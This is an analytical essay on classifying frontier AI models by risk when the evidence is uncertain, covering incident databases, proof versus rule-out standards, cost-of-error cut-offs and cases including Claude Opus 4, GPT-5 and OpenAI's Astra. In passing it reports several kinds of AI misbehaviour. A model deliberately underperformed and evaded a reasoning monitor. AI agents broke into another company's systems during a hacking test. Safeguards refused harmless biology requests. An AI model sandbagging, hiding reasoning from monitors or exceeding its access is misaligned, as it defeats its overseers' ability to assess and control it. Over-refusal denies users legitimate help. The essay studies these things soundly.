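Suppose AI materially helps with ten killings a year. If police examine the chatbot records in half of them, publish what they find in half of those, and reporters cover 80% of the published cases, a database that depends on news coverage will record two that year. If it records four the next year, AI may have helped with twice as many killings, or police may have started examining the records in every case. Readers can't tell which from the database alone.

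One well-documented case in an incident database is enough to prove that a type of harm is real, and the details may reveal which safeguard failed. These databases are a poor source for estimating how often such harm occurs.

### A death linked to a cyberattack

In June 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for hospitals in south-east London, and demanded a ransom. Hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures.

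A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

This is rare official confirmation that a cyberattack contributed to a death. It doesn't show that the patient would have lived without the attack, so it fits the test of material contribution better than the but-for test. Nobody has publicly linked AI to the attack, so the incident supports only one part of the case for placing cyber misuse in a high risk class. It supports the claim that attacks on hospital services can kill, but not the claim about how much AI helps attackers.

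In 2020, a woman died after a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go to another city. Early reports called it the first death from a cyberattack. Prosecutors later concluded that they couldn't show the delay had caused her death, because she was already so ill. A database based only on the early reports would have counted a death that prosecutors couldn't attribute to the attack.

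Both cases involved one known patient and an obvious disruption. If an attack delayed treatment for thousands of people by a few days, some might die earlier, and investigators could not find the cause by examining a single patient. Researchers would have to compare death rates with those at similar hospitals. The number of deaths officially linked to attacks is therefore probably lower than the true number, though nobody knows by how much.

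### Why few past deaths settle little

Chatbots have been popular since late 2022, and no public investigation has found that one enabled an attack with thousands of victims. People who doubt that AI could help with mass killing can cite this record. It is evidence against frequent attacks, because somebody would almost certainly have noticed ten a year.

A few years without an incident provide much less information about rare events than about common ones. Suppose the true yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is either 0.3% or 1.5%, the experts' two estimates. The chance of four years without one is 98.8% at the lower rate and 94.1% at the higher. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the lower one at 51%, so four years without such an epidemic barely help distinguish between estimates that differ by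 a factor of five.

The same is true of smaller attacks. If four years had passed without an AI-assisted attack that killed more than 50 people, the true rate of such attacks could still be as high as 0.75 a year, or three every four years, at the usual 95% confidence level.

These calculations also assume that the risk has stayed the same. For most of those four years, models were weaker than today's, and the most capable ones had safeguards. A developer classifying a new model needs to know what would happen with that model, but the record covers only earlier ones.

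The few deaths that have occurred don't confirm a high risk classification. An incident in which a man asked a chatbot general questions before an attack shows that people with violent plans use chatbots, as expected for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could have helped him kill thousands.

Failed attempts would be more informative than successful mass killings, because there are probably far more of them. A record of what people asked for, whether the model helped and where the plan failed would show which obstacles still stop attackers. Police forces and AI companies hold most of that information and publish only selected cases.

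## How certain the classifier must be

An assessor often can't tell from tests, trials, forecasts and incident records whether a model has reached a capability threshold. She still has to assign a class, and her choice depends on the burden of proof. Under a *proof standard*, she puts the model in the high class only if the evidence shows that it has the dangerous ability. Under a *rule-out standard*, she puts it there unless the evidence shows that it lacks the ability.

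A criminal court applies a proof standard to guilt, while a medicines regulator applies something closer to a rule-out standard, because a company has to show that a new drug is acceptably safe before selling it. The two standards give the same result when the evidence is clear. But if an assessor sees a 20% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, the model is in the low class under a proof standard and in the high class under a rule-out standard. Putting it in the high class on that evidence would be a *precautionary classification*.

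### Why a test can rule out a danger without proving one

Most tests measure only one of the things an attacker would need, so a low score is stronger evidence that a model is below a threshold than a high score is that the model has reached it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

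Suppose an assessor initially estimates a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would score high on her test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 40% of the time, because many harmless models can give the textbook answers. Out of 1,000 such models, 95 dangerous and 360 harmless ones would score high, while 5 dangerous and 540 harmless ones would score low. A high score raises the chance that the model is dangerous only to 21% (95 of 455), but a low score cuts it to 0.9% (5 of 545).

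A model that scores low may still have hidden abilities, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do with better prompting or tools. A model might also score low deliberately. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers told the model to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. If hidden abilities let 15 of the 100 dangerous models in the example score low, instead of 5, a model that scored low would have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous.

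### The cost-of-error rule

Whether 2.7% is low enough depends on the costs of being wrong. A *false alarm* puts a harmless model in the high class, at a cost F. A *miss* puts a dangerous model in the low class, at a cost M. If the probability of danger is p, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F for the high class and p × M for the low one. The high class is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

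If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The model with the low score would fall just below the high class at 0.9%, but would be in it at 2.7%.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Classify high above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 11 | 99 | 10% |
| 33 | 99 | 25% |
| 99 | 99 | 50% |

A rule-out standard corresponds to a low probability cut-off and a proof standard to a high one, so an assessor can also choose one in between. She doesn't need an exact probability. If her estimates range from 3% to 30%, a cut-off of 1% gives a clear answer because the whole range is above it, but a cut-off of 10% does not.

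The weight given to a miss should reflect only the harm that putting the model in the high class would have prevented. If the required safeguards would stop only half of the harm from misuse, M falls from 99 to 49.5 and the cut-off rises to about 2%. Weak safeguards are therefore a poor reason to put more models in the high class, though they may justify withholding a model altogether.

The rule gives little guidance if someone treats a miss as almost infinitely bad. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about one in a million, and no existing test could bring the probability of danger that low. Every capable model would go into the high class, whatever its test results.

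### What false alarms cost

Much of the burden that classification places on a developer is delay. In August 2026, OpenAI had a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. These delays also followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test, so classification was not their only cause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

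Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

People who defend computer systems can lose the most, because they need some of the same help as attackers. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that required showing a software flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. A hospital's security team without access to Daybreak Blue would lose nearly all of this help, which it could use to decide which flaws to fix first.

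SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%. If 10 of every 100,000 biology requests were harmful, Astra's safeguards would refuse fewer than two more harmful requests than Sol's, and about 3,700 more harmless ones. The extra refusals of harmless requests could still be justified if one harmful answer might contribute to an epidemic.

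Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by exempting people they trust. Anthropic lets vetted organisations bypass some of its filters, and OpenAI has a similar programme for biology research. Because false alarms then do less harm, the cut-off is lower, which strengthens the case for precaution towards everyone else.

### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

In May 2025, Anthropic used its "ASL-3" protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required them for any model that had reached a threshold for weapons, and for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe before releasing it without these protections.

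Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company came to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It decided then to apply the protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary, partly to gain practice with them. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It added that a model's status takes longer to determine as models get closer to a threshold, which is when a rule-out standard matters most.

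OpenAI took the same approach that summer. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as High for biological and chemical risks in July, and did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August. In both cases it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

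Astra is the clearest case so far of a precautionary classification that was later confirmed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It isolated Astra's testing environments, strengthened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

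OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It didn't say whether its new controls met the framework's condition for continuing to develop a Critical model, so outsiders can't tell whether a partial pause was enough.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but this was weak evidence because Astra might have seen those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

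The most direct evidence came from trials on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. It broke through a widely used browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to attack that version too, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

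The outside security firm Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One version of the Critical threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and the expert trials that OpenAI described in detail covered two products. Someone applying a strict proof standard could have asked for more evidence, but under a rule-out standard the browser result alone would have been enough for a Critical classification.

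OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It had trained the model to resist users who try to trick it. In one hacking test, Astra refused 91.5% of such attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would have a 36% chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI therefore checks conversations with separate filters and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user requested.

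OpenAI put many of the internal controls in place while it was still unsure. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent most of August under weaker controls.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the safeguards report because the full version contains details that could help attackers.

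Under the cost-of-error rule, this arrangement creates a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. A developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through delays and lost sales, but other people bear most of the loss from a miss. If a false alarm causes 1 unit of loss and a miss causes 99, the cut-off is 1% when everyone's losses count. If the developer bears the whole unit for a false alarm but only 9 of the 99 for a miss, its own cut-off is 10%. It would put a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous in the low class, although the public would be better off if the model were in the high class.

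Competition adds to the problem. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't easily verify, so a company with weaker standards can claim to be as careful as its rivals and pressure them to lower theirs. They propose common minimum thresholds, which companies could make stricter, and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached them.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, but they depend on the developer for access and time. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete some of its planned tests of how easily people can monitor Astra, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Evaluators also don't make the decision. OpenAI's leadership decided how much weight to give Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets, which was one piece of evidence among several.

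A regulator can make a decision binding, but its incentives may be skewed towards false alarms, because the public will blame an official more readily for an attack than for a medicine that arrived a year late. If the official counts only a tenth of the harm from false alarms, her cut-off falls from 1% to about 0.1%. She may also know less about the model than the people who built it.

### What regulators can demand when in doubt

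The EU's AI Act places part of the burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the argument, and the European Commission can reject it.

The Commission can also demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. It can then ask for safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. To meet that standard, the Commission needs more than an inability to rule out a danger, but it doesn't need proof of one. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

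California's SB 53 gives officials much less power over classification. The attorney general can seek penalties against a developer that breaks its own published framework, but no official can overrule the developer's classification merely because the evidence is unclear.

Governments can also informally ask developers to slow a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns. Such a request can be quick, but outsiders have no stated standard of proof to check it against.

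### Safety margins

A *safety margin* is the gap between the point where a danger probably begins and the earlier point where a developer acts. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of about 60 on some test. If repeated runs differ by up to 5 points, and better tools could add 8 points after release, the developer should act at 47.

Margins can also hide how cautious a classification is. When OpenAI tested Astra's knowledge of biology, it counted refusals as correct answers so that it wouldn't underestimate the model. On one test of 60 questions, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, past OpenAI's 80% warning mark. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If Astra had answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have scored about 86% and passed the mark without the generous scoring.

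An assessor who scores generously, sets a low warning threshold and then applies a 1% cut-off has allowed for some of the same doubts three times. It would be clearer to estimate the danger as accurately as possible and leave most of the caution to the cut-off, where other people can see and challenge it.

### How a class can be lowered

To lower a model's capability class, a developer needs new evidence about the model's abilities or a new threshold, because better safeguards don't change the class. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. OpenAI says that laboratory trials with people may change its view that Astra belongs at the High level for biology.

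One reassuring trial may not be enough to rule out danger with the required certainty. In the earlier example, a high test score left a 21% chance that the model was dangerous. Suppose the developer then runs a trial that has a 10% chance of finding no benefit to novices if the model is dangerous and a 90% chance if it is harmless. Finding no benefit would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 2.9%, still above the 1% cut-off. A second trial with the same result would lower it to 0.3%, provided the two trials didn't share a flaw, such as participants who were bad at using AI.

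The developer has a reason to keep looking until it finds evidence for a lower class. It could guard against this by announcing beforehand which trials it will run, what result would justify that class, and that it will publish every trial. It should also demand more certainty before publishing a model's weights, because it couldn't undo the release.

In the EU, the developer of a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can request a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Requiring new reasons prevents the developer from repeating the same argument until an official gives in.

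### Precaution without an exit

Critics can object that a precautionary class loses its meaning if models are put in it on suspicion and never taken out. If every new model is classed as High, the label no longer helps anyone tell them apart. OpenAI's record partly supports the objection. A year after GPT-5, OpenAI was still "treating" new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as High for biology, and in September it did the same with GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest and fastest model in that family. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have moved a released model to a lower class.

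When a model's class is unsettled, it can also be unclear which promises apply. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post, points out that in 2023 the company promised to define its next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, it had not publicly defined ASL-4 in its policy. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked. One reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was only treating as if it had, and whether the company had therefore technically kept its promise.

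The main reply is that a class exists to trigger safeguards, whether or not anyone has proved the danger. If most new models might help someone make a biological weapon, most of them should have those safeguards. The higher levels also still separate some models from others. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking in September, but GPT-6 Sol and Luna only High.

This is a good argument for the safeguards, but not for leaving the class undecided indefinitely. A false alarm does more harm the longer it lasts, and a developer that never expects to lower a class has little reason to pay for the trials that could settle the question. Readers also lose track of which classes are based on proof. The Astra system card describes the model in one place as "precautionarily treated as High" for biology, and in another as having reached that level.

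Developers could fix much of this by recording whether the evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold or only fails to rule that out, what evidence would lower the model's class, and when the class will be reviewed. If the developer has learned nothing new by then, the model should keep its class, since a missed deadline isn't evidence of safety. But the developer should have to explain publicly why it hasn't run the trials.
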